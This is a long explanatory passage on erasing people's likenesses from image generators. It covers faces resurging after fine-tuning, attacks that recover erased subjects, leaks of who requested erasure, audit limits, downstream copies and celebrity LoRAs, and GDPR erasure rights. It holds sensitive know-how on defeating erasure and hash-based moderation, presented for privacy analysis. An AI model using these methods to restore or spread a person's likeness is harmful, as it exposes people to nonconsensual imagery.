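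They also found that a model could draw an erased object when prompted for something else, such as a car when asked for an airplane. This happened in fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts. They didn't check whether an erased person can turn up in somebody else's portrait.

The "unrelated" training pictures in the main test showed other people, but they were still celebrity portraits. Fine-tuning on landscapes might cause less resurgence. Faces are a common subject for fine-tuning, however, so the test reasonably reflects what happens to published models.

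### Why the faces came back

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model in which every calculation is linear. In this model an erased face corresponds to a set of directions, C, and a perfect erasure leaves no weight along any of them. Further training pushes the weights along another set of directions, S, which depends on the new pictures. If every direction in S were at right angles to C, the erased part would stay empty. But portraits of different people have a lot in common, so some overlap is likely. The researchers derive a minimum for the push along C:

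push ≥ 2 √(1 − α) √γ

where 1 − α is the share of noise in the training picture and γ measures the overlap between S and C, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. They also derive a minimum for the resulting change in the weights:

change ≥ 2 √(1 − α) √γ / (αλ + 1 − α)

where λ measures how much the new pictures vary along the erased directions. If they hardly vary there, the new data does little to hold the weights in place and a small push moves them a long way. With α = 0.8 and an overlap of only 0.01, for example, the push is at least 0.09. The weights then change by at least 0.09 if λ is 1, but by at least 0.37 if λ is 0.05.

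The paper concludes that some resurgence is inevitable whenever directions overlap at all, but its formulas don't quite support that. It defines γ as the smallest overlap among the directions involved, so a single fine-tuning direction at right angles to C would make γ zero, and the formulas would no longer guarantee any resurgence. They also give only the size of the change, not whether it leads back to the old face. Real image generators aren't linear either, as the paper acknowledges. The explanation is plausible, but the measurements in the table are much stronger evidence than the proof.

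The researchers conjecture that UCE held because it redirects the name itself, while MACE redirects only the words around it and relies on training for the rest, which further training may undo. Because UCE changes only the cross-attention tables, they tried retraining just those tables, and then every weight in the model. The detector still recognised erased people in at most 0.4% of portraits, whether UCE had erased 5, 10 or 100 celebrities.

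UCE's near-zero score may partly reflect damage to the model. Lu and colleagues found that UCE's pictures of the people it was supposed to keep deteriorated quickly beyond about ten erased names, and a model that draws all celebrities badly would also score close to zero. Damage probably isn't the whole explanation, since the erasure held just as well with only five names.

UCE's resistance also applies only to subjects it can erase. After the researchers used it to erase violence, hate and similar content, classifiers still flagged 64.9% of the edited model's pictures as unsafe, before any further training. UCE is much better suited to erasing a face tied to a name, although a user can describe an actor's best-known role without typing his name.

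### Brad Pitt, Angelina Jolie and Lionel Messi

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, found the same instability with a different design, and their results are less favorable to UCE. They erased one subject at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the edited model on ten other subjects in turn, using 50 generated pictures of each. They used a classifier to measure how often the erased person appeared.

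| Person | Unedited model | ESD, before and after | MACE, before and after | UCE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Pitt | 68% | 3%, then 54% | 4%, then 33% | 4%, then 24% |
| Angelina Jolie | 92% | 8%, then 52% | 28%, then 32% | 34%, then 36% |
| Lionel Messi | 71% | 8%, then 55% | 28%, then 38% | 24%, then 36% |

George and colleagues count a subject as revived only if it passes both a classifier threshold and a CLIP score threshold. By that rule, the extra training revived none of these three people in the models edited with MACE or UCE. But after that training, the classifier recognised Brad Pitt in a third of the MACE-edited model's portraits, about half the unedited model's rate, and Pitt could reasonably call that a revival.

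The two studies used different detectors, different numbers of erased people and different training data, so it's hard to say why UCE did worse here. For Jolie, the problem was mostly that UCE had left her recognisable in a third of the pictures to begin with. A developer can't assume from the MIT figures that a UCE edit will hold for a particular person, and would have to test the model on that person before and after each update.

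A 2026 paper with nearly the same title, *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, examines the internals of edited models rather than their outputs. It reports that many leading methods seem to work mainly because the features in a model's last layer no longer align with the classifier that uses them. The finding concerns models that end in a classifier, but if something similar happens in image generators, erasure mostly breaks the connection between the learned features and the output, and further training can restore it.

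Several groups have designed erasure methods to withstand deliberate recovery or later training, but these seem to handle fewer subjects than other methods. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, ran the official code of twelve methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and counted how many objects each could erase before it stopped forgetting properly or damaged the model. UCE could erase 20 and MACE ten. Among the methods built to be robust, STEREO could erase three, and AdvUnlearn and Meta-Unlearning one each, which is too few for a developer with thousands of removal requests.

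### Other routes to an erased face

Fine-tuning can bring back an erased face by accident. Researchers have also tried to recover erased subjects on purpose, often successfully, sometimes with full access to the model's weights and sometimes only by sending it prompts.

Xiang and colleagues used their method, VisualErase, to erase Taylor Swift's likeness from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared it with ESD and STEREO in seven tests of whether the likeness could be recovered. Six tests used text other than her plain name, and one used no text. The figures are the share of pictures in which Giphy's detector recognised her.

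| Test | Unedited model | ESD | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her name | 100% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Other text, highest of six tests | 100% | 98% | 0% | 8% |
| No text | 100% | 96% | 94% | 6% |

STEREO would have passed any check that relied on text, but in the test without text the detector recognised Swift almost every time. STEREO had blocked the routes from text to her face but left the model able to draw it. VisualErase did far better, at 8%, and even that may be an overestimate. In the tests with other text, the detector identified eight of its pictures as Swift, but the VisualErase paper reports that none of them resembled her on inspection. VisualErase also damaged ordinary pictures less than STEREO did, with an FID of 13.8 against 18.3 (lower is better).

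These are the best published figures for erasing a celebrity, but they cover only Swift, a very famous woman, in a model from 2022. None of the seven tests involved the kind of further training that undid ESD, so it is unknown whether her likeness would return after an ordinary update to the model.

Recovery matters to the actor more as a test of what the developer has told him than as a practical danger, because somebody determined to fake a picture of him would find it easier to upload a photograph to another service. If an outsider can recover his face without a photograph of him, his likeness is still in the weights, whatever the model produces when prompted with his name.

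### What edited weights reveal about the people erased

An erasure can also expose the person who asked for it. Deng and colleagues showed in October 2026 that anyone with a model's weights from before and after an edit can often work out what the developer erased, and how many subjects the edit covered, without generating any images.

The toy UCE calculation with two-number embeddings shows why this is possible. The edited table turned any embedding (x, y) into (0, x + y), while the original left it unchanged. Subtracting the original from the edited table gives a table that turns (x, y) into (−x, x). The result is zero for the preserved name, (0, 1). For the actor's name, (1, 0), it is (−1, 1), which is larger than the result for the third person's name. Someone who tried a list of names would therefore get the largest result for the actor's.

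The search is harder in real models because an edit affects many tables at once, but it still takes only seconds. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, the method recovered the exact list of erased objects in at least 94% of the edited models for every setting tested. It did about as well with artists' names, where the lowest rate was 92%, for ESD with ten artists.

Deng and colleagues left out faces because, in preliminary checks, the methods they tried on people's identities also damaged other pictures, so the changes in the weights reflected more than the erasure. Applying their result to people is therefore an extrapolation, though probably a safe one for name-based methods, since an artist's name is a person's name and the edit works in the same way.

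Suppose the private person asks a developer in confidence to erase her name, and the developer publishes the edited weights while the old version is still available. A former partner who suspects that she complained could compare the two versions on a list of names that includes hers and find that the developer had singled hers out. He would need to have her name already, or a directory that contains it, but people with a grudge usually know the name. She would also have gained nothing from the edit, because the model never connected her name with her face.

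The risk that an erasure will reveal who requested it depends on how the developer carries it out. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders can't compare them before and after the edit. If it leaves the person's photographs out of the next model it trains from scratch, the weights change throughout, so comparing them doesn't single her out. It could also hide her name among decoys, as LAION did with the links it removed, but erasing more names does more damage to the model. A developer that intends to publish edited weights should at least warn people of this risk before it accepts a confidential request.

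Similar leaks affect individual photographs. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026), a law review article on unlearning and privacy law, cites earlier work in which differences between a model's original and unlearned versions revealed information about the deleted data.

### The argument against relying on unlearning

Bogen and colleagues, a group of 37 computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that unlearning alone cannot make a generative model comply with a law or policy. Some of their premises apply better than others to a person's likeness.

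Few people would dispute that real removal means retraining the model without the data. Nearly all the methods that approximate retraining with a mathematical guarantee were built for older kinds of models, and their guarantees depend on assumptions that often fail in practice.

Retraining in turn requires someone to decide which examples to delete. For the private person, the developer might remove only the pictures that show her alone, or every family photograph, or even pictures in which she appears in the background. Deleting more pictures leaves less information about her in the data but also removes more of other people's pictures. The choice is difficult, but less so for a face than for the group's main example, Spider-Man, whose costume appears on children and cakes. A face belongs to one person, and the imitation thresholds suggest that a developer can miss a few hundred pictures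 without much effect on what the model generates when prompted with the person's name.

The next premise is that removing data doesn't guarantee anything about a model's output, because models generalise. The evidence is CommonCanvas, a generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse even though its data contains no unlicensed official pictures of him. But the data contains visitors' own photographs of Mickey, so the example mostly shows how hard it is to remove every picture of something. A generator trained on no pictures of the private person could draw her from her name only by luck.

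Generalisation matters more for likeness when the user supplies the missing information. Bogen and colleagues point out that a prompt can reintroduce what a developer has removed, and a reference image does this directly by showing the model the person's face. No change to the training data can prevent this, and it is the strongest part of their argument for faces.

They also hold that suppressing an output doesn't remove the data behind it. The resurgence experiments, most of which came out after the first version of their paper, support this for celebrities. Whether it matters depends on what the person wanted. If the actor objects to fake portraits on one popular service, a method that reliably stops them may be all he needs, but suppression doesn't help if he objects to anyone using his photographs without consent. The group thinks suppression is often what people care about.

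Their remaining premises concern side effects and misuse. Removing one thing from a model tends to damage others. For example, a tenth of the celebrities MACE was meant to preserve became unrecognisable. Controlling a model also doesn't control what people do with its pictures, so somebody can still use a harmless, flattering portrait of the actor to advertise a fraudulent investment.

They therefore conclude that regulators should ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts instead of expecting perfect results, and they think technical methods are unlikely to improve much soon. Hutson and colleagues accept most of the limits but are more hopeful. They see unlearning as a partial remedy to combine with collecting less data, differential privacy and outside supervision. They also want the remedy to match the harm, with targeted unlearning for lesser violations and destruction of the whole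 model for serious ones.

The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since both treat unlearning as one tool among several. The VisualErase results make the prediction of slow progress look more doubtful than it did in 2024. The larger problem is that, with a proportionate remedy, someone still has to check whether the developer has carried it out.

### How the private person could check

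She can't check whether the erasure worked by typing her name into the model, because she'll get a picture of a stranger both before and after the developer acts on her request. Asking for a picture of a family beside a lake won't help either, unless the model had memorised the photograph, which is unlikely.

*Membership inference* is a better candidate. Carlini and colleagues used this kind of test to identify 71% of the training pictures of their small models, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

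Suppose the old model used three of her twelve photographs, and the developer says that it has retrained without any of them. A test this accurate would flag none of the twelve about 89% of the time if the claim is true, but only about 2% of the time if it is false. A clean result would therefore be good evidence for the claim.

A full-size generator is a much harder target. If the test found only 5% of the training pictures there, with the same rate of false alarms, it would flag none of her photographs 78% of the time even if the developer had lied. A clean result would be almost worthless to her. (The 5% is only an illustration, and both calculations assume that the test's mistakes on different photographs are independent.)

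The same weak test would work better for the actor because he has so many photographs. If the model had used about 2,500 of his 12,000, the test would flag around 220. If it had used none, the test would flag around 120, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 20 or 30. He could easily tell the difference, provided the test doesn't err in the same way on all his press photographs.

Published error rates for large generators depend heavily on what is being tested. Deng and colleagues adapted a membership test to identify which of 1,000 objects a developer had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The test used the model from both before and after the edit. With one erased object, it was correct 42% of the time for ESD, 60% for UCE and about 80% for two newer methods. With five erased objects, it identified between 4.8% and 48.2% of them. People checking their own requests seldom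 have both versions of a model, and they have neither for the leading commercial services.

Training involves randomness, and Bogen and colleagues note that retraining on the same data can noticeably change a model's pictures. A change in the output after a supposed deletion therefore doesn't show that the developer deleted anything.

Better tests would not solve the problem completely. Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can prove unlearning by inspecting a model, however good the tools. Their reasoning, applied to the lake photograph, goes like this:

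1. Each training step moves the weights by the average of the pushes from one batch of pictures, which for Stable Diffusion 1.1 meant 2,048 of them.
2. Different batches can have nearly the same average. If the developer swaps the lake photograph for another family snapshot, the average changes by only 1/2,048 of the difference between the two pictures' pushes. With hundreds of millions of pictures available, the developer can look for a replacement that makes this difference tiny.
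3. By doing the same for every step that used one of her photographs, the developer can write a training record that never mentions her and still arrives at almost exactly the same weights.
4. The same weights are therefore consistent with having used her photographs and with never having used them.

If approximate unlearning only requires weights close to some result of training without her photographs, the developer could claim to meet that standard without changing the model at all. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning only makes sense as a description of a procedure. A developer can show that it ran a suitable procedure under outside scrutiny, but it can't use the finished weights as proof.

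The small differences left by a forgery can grow over later training steps, so an auditor who repeated the recorded training exactly might expose it. In practice, honest training runs also differ slightly when repeated on different chips, so the auditor has to allow some margin, which a forger can use. The argument also works best for photographs that had little effect on the model. If a model reproduces the lake photograph almost perfectly, no ordinary snapshot could have taken its place in training, and she would have strong evidence that the developer used it.

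She can therefore sometimes catch a developer that has not complied, but she can't confirm compliance from the model alone. An independent auditor with access to the training files and the retraining could help her. The auditor could search the new training set for her photographs by web address, by hash and by appearance. It could then watch the retraining run, or check the run's records as it proceeds, and confirm that the service is using the resulting weights. She would have to trust the auditor and, for the search by appearance, hand over her photographs again.

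## Copies, fine-tunes and models built from other models

Suppose a developer retrains its model without the actor's photographs, and an auditor confirms that the developer's service now runs on the new weights. Retraining doesn't change existing copies of the old checkpoint, so everyone who downloaded it still has a model that can generate his likeness. People who built other models from the old checkpoint still have those as well. Copies, fine-tunes and merges of an earlier model are called downstream models, and there are a great many. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its platform grew to more than two million public models in 2025, and that its users increasingly publish models adapted from other people's.

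### What correcting the base model changes

If the old base model has weights W, and E is the correction that removes the actor, the corrected model has weights W + E. Publishing W + E has different effects on different downstream files.

| What someone has | Its weights | After the developer publishes W + E |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the old model | W | Draws the actor as before |
| Fine-tune of the old model | W + D, where D is the change from further training | Still draws him, unless the further training happened to weaken his likeness |
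| Merge of the old model with another | Often a weighted average of the two | Still draws him to some extent |
| LoRA of another subject, such as a watercolour style | L, a small set of changes | Draws him or not, depending on which base model the user loads |
| LoRA of the actor | L | Brings his face back, even on the corrected model |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 was fine-tuned from version 1.2, so erasing the actor from version 1.2 today would not change version 1.4. CompVis could repeat the later training from the edited version 1.2, but that would take far more computation than the edit, and further training can bring an erased face back.

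A merge combines the weights of two or more models in one file. In the two-number example of UCE, the method that rewrites a name in one calculation, the original table had the actor's name at (1, 0) and the edited table moved it to (0, 1). Averaging the two tables equally puts the name at (0.5, 0.5), so the merged model gets half the signal for the actor and half the signal for his replacement. It might draw a man who looks a little like the actor.

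A LoRA contains only its own changes, and the user's program adds them to a base model at the moment of use. If c is the embedding of the actor's name and g that of its replacement, a LoRA that alters the same table gives

before the correction: Wc + Lc

after the correction: Wg + Lc

The LoRA adds the same term, Lc, with either base model. A LoRA trained on the actor's face therefore still pushes the picture towards him, though perhaps less accurately, because it was trained with the old base model.

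### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its removal

Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, Stanford researchers had described this version as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. David Thiel, who had found the abuse images in LAION-5B, wanted developers to withdraw "tainted models" trained on the old data. A few days before the removal, David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher, had asked Runway why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained.

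Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face was unrelated to any request about a person's likeness, but it shows the limits of a developer deleting its own model. A volunteer account published a copy under nearly the same name and last changed the file on 7 September, nine days after Runway's page disappeared. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a thread on the platform's forum, a user called aki0327 asked how to get the missing model to train it further, and someone directed them to that copy, saying it had the same content.

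The copy has been very popular. Hugging Face lists roughly a month's downloads for each model:

| Date | Model | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Over 3 million |
| November 2025 | Volunteer copy | 2.36 million |
| March 2026 | Volunteer copy | 1.51 million |
| March 2026 | A second copy, kept as an archive | 163,000 |

The earliest figure comes from Hawkins and colleagues, the November figure from a Hugging Face listing of the volunteer account, and the two March figures from Hugging Face's *Image Generation* list. Downloads fell by about half in a little over a year, probably because of competition from newer models, since Runway's page was already gone at the start of that period. In March 2026, the volunteer copy of this 2022 model still had nearly as many downloads as its successor SDXL (1.78 million) and about 17 times as many as Stable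 Diffusion 3.5 Large. One person's software can download the same file many times, so these figures don't count people. They also leave out anyone who saved the model once and never needed to download it again.

Some copies were made from other copies. In July 2026 another account was offering a re-upload of the archive. According to the description on Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page, the archived file has the same hash as Runway's original. Hugging Face could find copies like these automatically by comparing hashes, but this would miss another version, made when a programmer converted the volunteer copy's weights to a different file format. The conversion changed the file's hash, although according to the new file's description, the programmer checked that the numbers matched.

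Runway's deletion therefore changed nothing for the actor. His 12,000 pictures are far above this model's threshold of 364, and anyone with a copy can still generate his likeness by typing his name. If the private person's photographs influenced the original model, they influenced all these copies equally.

### Celebrity models on Civitai

Most people who want generated pictures of a particular woman use an add-on or fine-tuned model that someone else has published for the purpose, rather than relying on a base model to reproduce her likeness. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford counted these add-ons and fine-tunes, which were mainly on Civitai, a site for sharing image models.

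Civitai let uploaders label their models, and one label was "Celebrity". The researchers first looked at models with this label and found that nearly all were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. They then used Civitai's programming interface to collect the records of all 34,439 models with the label up to December 2024. These models had been downloaded 14,908,183 times in total, and uploaders had labelled 80% of them as LoRAs.

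Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted identifiable women, one depicted a man, and two covered mixed groups. Forty-six of the 100 subjects worked in film or television, 25 were musicians, 14 were performers in adult films and 13 were internet personalities. These 100 models account for about 1.4 million downloads, less than a tenth of the total. The rest are spread over more than 34,000 models, so removing only the most popular ones would leave most of the activity unaffected.

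"Celebrity" was also a loose label. More than 1,000 of the models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers there. A collection like this could easily include the targeted person even if they aren't famous.

The count relies on what uploaders wrote, so it misses models without the label and any shared privately. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't run any of the models, so they judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy" but very few were tagged "nude", and the researchers suspect that uploaders disguised the models' purpose to stay within the site's rules.

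In a separate check, the researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, and judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict real people. Around 96% of those depicted women, which supports the earlier finding about women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of the variants judged to depict real people and Hugging Face only 197, although Hugging Face supplied a third of the sample.

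*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, found almost the same total using a different method. It surveyed 221,304 models and add-ons on Civitai, of which 33,804 were flagged as likenesses of real people.

### The ban and the archive

At the time of the Oxford study, Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people but allowed models that could produce them, so uploaders complied as long as their sample pictures were not sexual. Hawkins and colleagues called this a loophole.

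Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That number is plausible, since uploaders were adding almost 2,400 a month at the end of 2024, and five more months at that rate would have brought the Oxford total to about 46,000.

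Civitai had announced a short notice period for uploaders before it deleted the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save them, and one shared a program that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. By July 2025 they had re-uploaded more than 5,000, around a tenth of what Civitai deleted. That count does not include private copies or copies on other sites.

The re-uploaded files had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. The archivists kept an index on a separate website, where a visitor could enter a model's hash, old name or old Civitai address and get sample pictures and a link to the file. 404 Media found the models by searching this index for those listed in Wagner and Cetinic's spreadsheet of deleted models.

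The index would have been just as useful to the people in the pictures, or to Hugging Face. The spreadsheet listed each deleted model's hash, so the company could have compared the list with its own files and found any unchanged copies, even those with vague names. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it planned to moderate them.

### What the hosts have done since

It isn't clear what Hugging Face's rules required. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause in its content policy against content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, and conclude that every model of a real person they found there probably broke it. A few months later, 404 Media wrote that nothing in the policy explicitly banned such models. It quoted clauses on unlawful or deceptive content and on sexual content, but not the general one about consent. Either the policy had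 changed in between or 404 Media overlooked the broader clause. Under that clause, the targeted person only has to show that the LoRA depicts her, but under the narrower ones she has to show that it has an unlawful, deceptive or sexual purpose, which is not evident from a file called "Test model".

In July 2025, Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, sent Hugging Face a list of models, and the company removed some of them. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, several others stayed up, including a video model based on an actress's appearance in a film released when she was 15. Hugging Face did not ban the accounts responsible or say whether it was looking for such models itself. Its spokeswoman asked people to report them.

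A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was hosting more than a dozen LoRAs meant for making fake nude pictures of people in and around politics. Most of the accounts from the earlier investigation still existed, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files.

Leaving the accounts open seems a missed opportunity, because a few people do much of the uploading. On Civitai, 2,804 users had uploaded the 34,439 celebrity models, and one had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning such users and asking for evidence of consent before hosting any model of a real person. Civitai's record on child abuse material gives some reason to think that hosts can enforce a rule if they try. The researchers found no models on the site designed for photorealistic pictures of minors, and Civitai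 said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse material.

Outside pressure on Hugging Face increased in July 2026, when the European nonprofit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an audit of Spaces, the tools that people run on Hugging Face's servers through a web browser. Seven of nine highly ranked tools undressed a person in an uploaded photograph on request, which doesn't require a LoRA of the victim. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that the European Union was then close to banning undressing apps, while these tools are a step upstream of those apps.

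Two days after the audit, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to the company's chief executive for her side of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked how many such tools the company had found and removed, and how people could notify it that somebody had used one against them. She also asked it to explain its reported statement that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. She requested a reply by 20 August, but none appears to be public. In an August update, AI Forensics argued that detecting such tools automatically is feasible. Both claims could be true, since finding a tool by its description and files is much easier than checking every picture it makes. The European Commission was also examining the findings, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

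If the large platforms adopted stricter rules, people could still share files elsewhere. In *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied forums whose members make fake intimate pictures of real people. They found that members exchange tools, strategies and images across several platforms, and that those with more technical skill gather in particular communities, such as 4chan.

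### Deleting a LoRA and making it again

Suppose the stranger uploads his LoRA of the targeted person to Hugging Face, she reports it, and the company deletes it within a day. This is much simpler than removing the actor from a base model, because her likeness was in one small file. Deleting that file requires no unlearning method and doesn't affect how well a model depicts anyone else. The platform can also keep the file's hash and reject the same file if somebody uploads it again.

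The stranger still has the file on his computer, and if he lost it, he could train another from the same twenty photographs in about 15 minutes. That would cost about a dollar at $4 an hour for a graphics chip, the rate Verma and colleagues use in their $600,000 estimate for retraining Stable Diffusion, the base model. The new file would also get past the platform's list of hashes. LoRA training starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same photographs gives slightly different weights and a completely different hash.

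Deletion still helps her against everyone except the stranger. Other visitors to the platform can no longer download the model of her face, and most of them have neither her photographs nor much reason to collect them. An early report helps much more than a late one, because every download before the deletion leaves another copy. The celebrity models on Civitai averaged about 430 downloads each.

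The LoRA doesn't work without a suitable base model, so in principle removing the base model would also disable it. But every copy of the base model would have to disappear, and the volunteer copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how unlikely that is. The political LoRAs that Transformer found were made for BigLust, a model that people mostly use to generate pornography, and the makers of such a model have little reason to withdraw it.

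### Models in the dark

Unlike the targeted person, the actor usually doesn't know which file contains his face. Suppose he finds an app that makes portraits of him when users type his name. The app's owner downloaded a merged model from a sharing site, and a hobbyist had made it from two fine-tunes of the volunteer copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The owner knows where the merged model came from, and the hobbyist knows which fine-tunes went into it, but Runway, which released the original model, doesn't know the app exists.

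Graßhoff and colleagues call derived models of this kind "models in the dark", meaning that they sit further down the chain and aren't transparent enough for anyone to trace. Each one puts another copy of the personal data in another organisation's hands. The result of a complaint therefore depends on where in the chain the person makes it. If the actor persuades only the app's owner to erase him, the hobbyist's merge still draws him, and the app still does if he persuades only the first developer. Graßhoff and colleagues add that real chains are messier than this one, with models branching, recombining and sometimes feeding back into each other.

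The app's owner also can't check whether the actor is in the training pictures, because it doesn't have them. Even if his pictures were there, the model might not have learned them, so Graßhoff and colleagues argue that anyone assessing what a model has stored must examine the model itself. This is easy for an actor, since prompting the model with his name produces his face, but much harder for the private person, whose name produces a stranger's face.

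### Updates, licences and family trees

Whether a developer can correct a model after release depends mostly on how it released the model. Graßhoff and colleagues distinguish three cases. A company that only runs its model as a service has to update it in one place. A company that supplied the model to particular customers can send each a new version and require them by contract to switch to it, as the French data protection authority has suggested. A developer that published the model openly, as Meta did with its language model Llama, has almost no chance of reaching everyone. Llama has been downloaded more than a billion times. The duties to notify recipients under European law differ between these cases.

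One proposal for open models is an update mechanism like the one in ordinary software. Its proponents see three obstacles: the size of the files, weak enforcement, and the growing popularity of models that anyone can download and run. File size seems the least serious. If the volunteer copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 3.44 gigabytes, like version 1.4, its downloads in March 2026 came to around 5,000 terabytes, which the platform carried without any special arrangement.

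Enforcement is much harder. An update reaches only people who accept it, and someone who runs a model at home to make fake pictures of the actor will refuse it. Updates might work well for companies, which have reputations and regulators to think about. Even a willing user who owns a fine-tune would lose their own work by replacing it with the corrected base model.

Licence terms have the same weakness. Stable Diffusion's original licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, tells users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model, and the converted copy from 2026 inherited this licence. But Runway didn't publish a corrected version of 1.5, so users had no newer version to switch to, and nobody seems to have read the clause as a duty to stop using the old one. A clause that required users to delete withdrawn versions would be clearer. It would give a developer grounds to act against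 a company, but would do little about an anonymous account.

A record of each model's ancestry would at least show who should receive a correction. Graßhoff and colleagues leave the design of such records to future work. Some informal records exist. The programmer who converted the volunteer copy named it as the source, and the filenames of the political LoRAs showed which base model they were for. Where the uploader gives no source, an investigator who can obtain the files could compare weights, since a fine-tune usually stays fairly close to the model it came from. The archivists who renamed their files "Test model" would also leave the ancestry field blank, so records would mostly help to correct models whose owners were willing to be found.

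Corrections can also come too late or be too indirect to matter. As more models contribute to a downstream one, its link to any single ancestor weakens. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that passing an update along does not guarantee erasure in every descendant.

### A correction that fits related models

Somebody who owns a fine-tune needs a correction they can apply to their own file. For name-based edits there may be one. In UCE's formula the old table appears at the front of every term, so it can move outside the brackets:

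W = Wᵒˡᵈ A, where A = (Σᵢ gᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼ pⱼᵀ) (Σᵢ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼ pⱼᵀ)⁻¹

As before, each c is the embedding of a name to erase, g that of its replacement and p that of a name to preserve. A depends only on these embeddings, which come from the text encoder. If a fine-tune has its own table F and its maker left the text encoder unchanged, the owner can replace F with FA, and the actor's name will then produce roughly what the replacement produced in that fine-tune before. The same holds for a merge, and the owner doesn't need to know which models were merged.

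For early Stable Diffusion models, A would be a 768 by 768 table of numbers, which takes about 2.4 megabytes. The same file could be used for every cross-attention layer of every descendant model with the same text encoder.

This is only arithmetic, and UCE's limits still apply: an edit can leave a face partly recognisable, and editing out a long list of names damages the model. A fine-tune may also have learned the actor's face through other words, such as the name of his best-known character. Methods that train the weights, such as ESD, have no equivalent shortcut. A developer could publish the change E for others to add to their fine-tunes, but it calculated E for the old base model, so the effect on a fine-tune whose weights have since changed is uncertain.

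Publishing A would also reveal the list of names. Anyone could multiply it by the embedding of each name in a directory and see which embeddings change most, much as Deng and colleagues recovered erased subjects by comparing weights. The private person might mind this a great deal, though the actor probably wouldn't, since everybody knows he is in the model.

Correcting the base model leaves the LoRA's own term, Lc, in place, so the targeted person would also need the stranger who made the LoRA to correct it. He chose the word that triggers her face, and it may not be her name.

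## Whether the right to erasure reaches a trained model

In the European Union, a person who wants their likeness removed may be able to insist on it. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The duty falls on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. If a developer keeps a folder of the actor's photographs, the right plainly covers the folder. To extend it to the weights, he needs four premises:

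1. The model holds personal data about him.
2. One of the grounds for erasure in Article 17 applies.
3. The developer can identify his data in the model.
4. The remedy he wants is proportionate.

The actor's main difficulty is likely to be the cost of the remedy. The private person will struggle to show that the model contains anything about her. The targeted person has the strongest claim in principle, because the LoRA trained on her likeness satisfies all four premises, but the law may not apply to the stranger who made it.

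### Personal data in the weights

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that large language models store none. A model splits the name Mia Müller into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record how fragments tend to follow one another. A fragment like "ller" carries no information about anybody, whereas the IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers that the EU's Court of Justice has counted as personal data each point to a particular person.

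Researchers had nevertheless extracted personal details from language models, in one case for $200 in queries. The commissioner replied that this figure left out the expertise, the time and the nine terabytes of data needed to check the results, and that such attacks may be illegal in Germany. A person is legally identifiable only by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and the commissioner concluded that these attacks do not qualify. On this view, people can demand erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model. *Language models with and without personal data*, an analysis by the law firm VISCHER, notes that the Danish authority took the same position, but the analysis rejects a blanket answer in either direction.

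Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national authorities agree on common positions, rejected the general claim. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the chance is insignificant that someone could extract their data from the weights or get it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Authorities should consider the cost, the time and the available technology, and should expect more testing of a published model than of one that only employees can use. If the developer can't document all this, the authority may conclude that it has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

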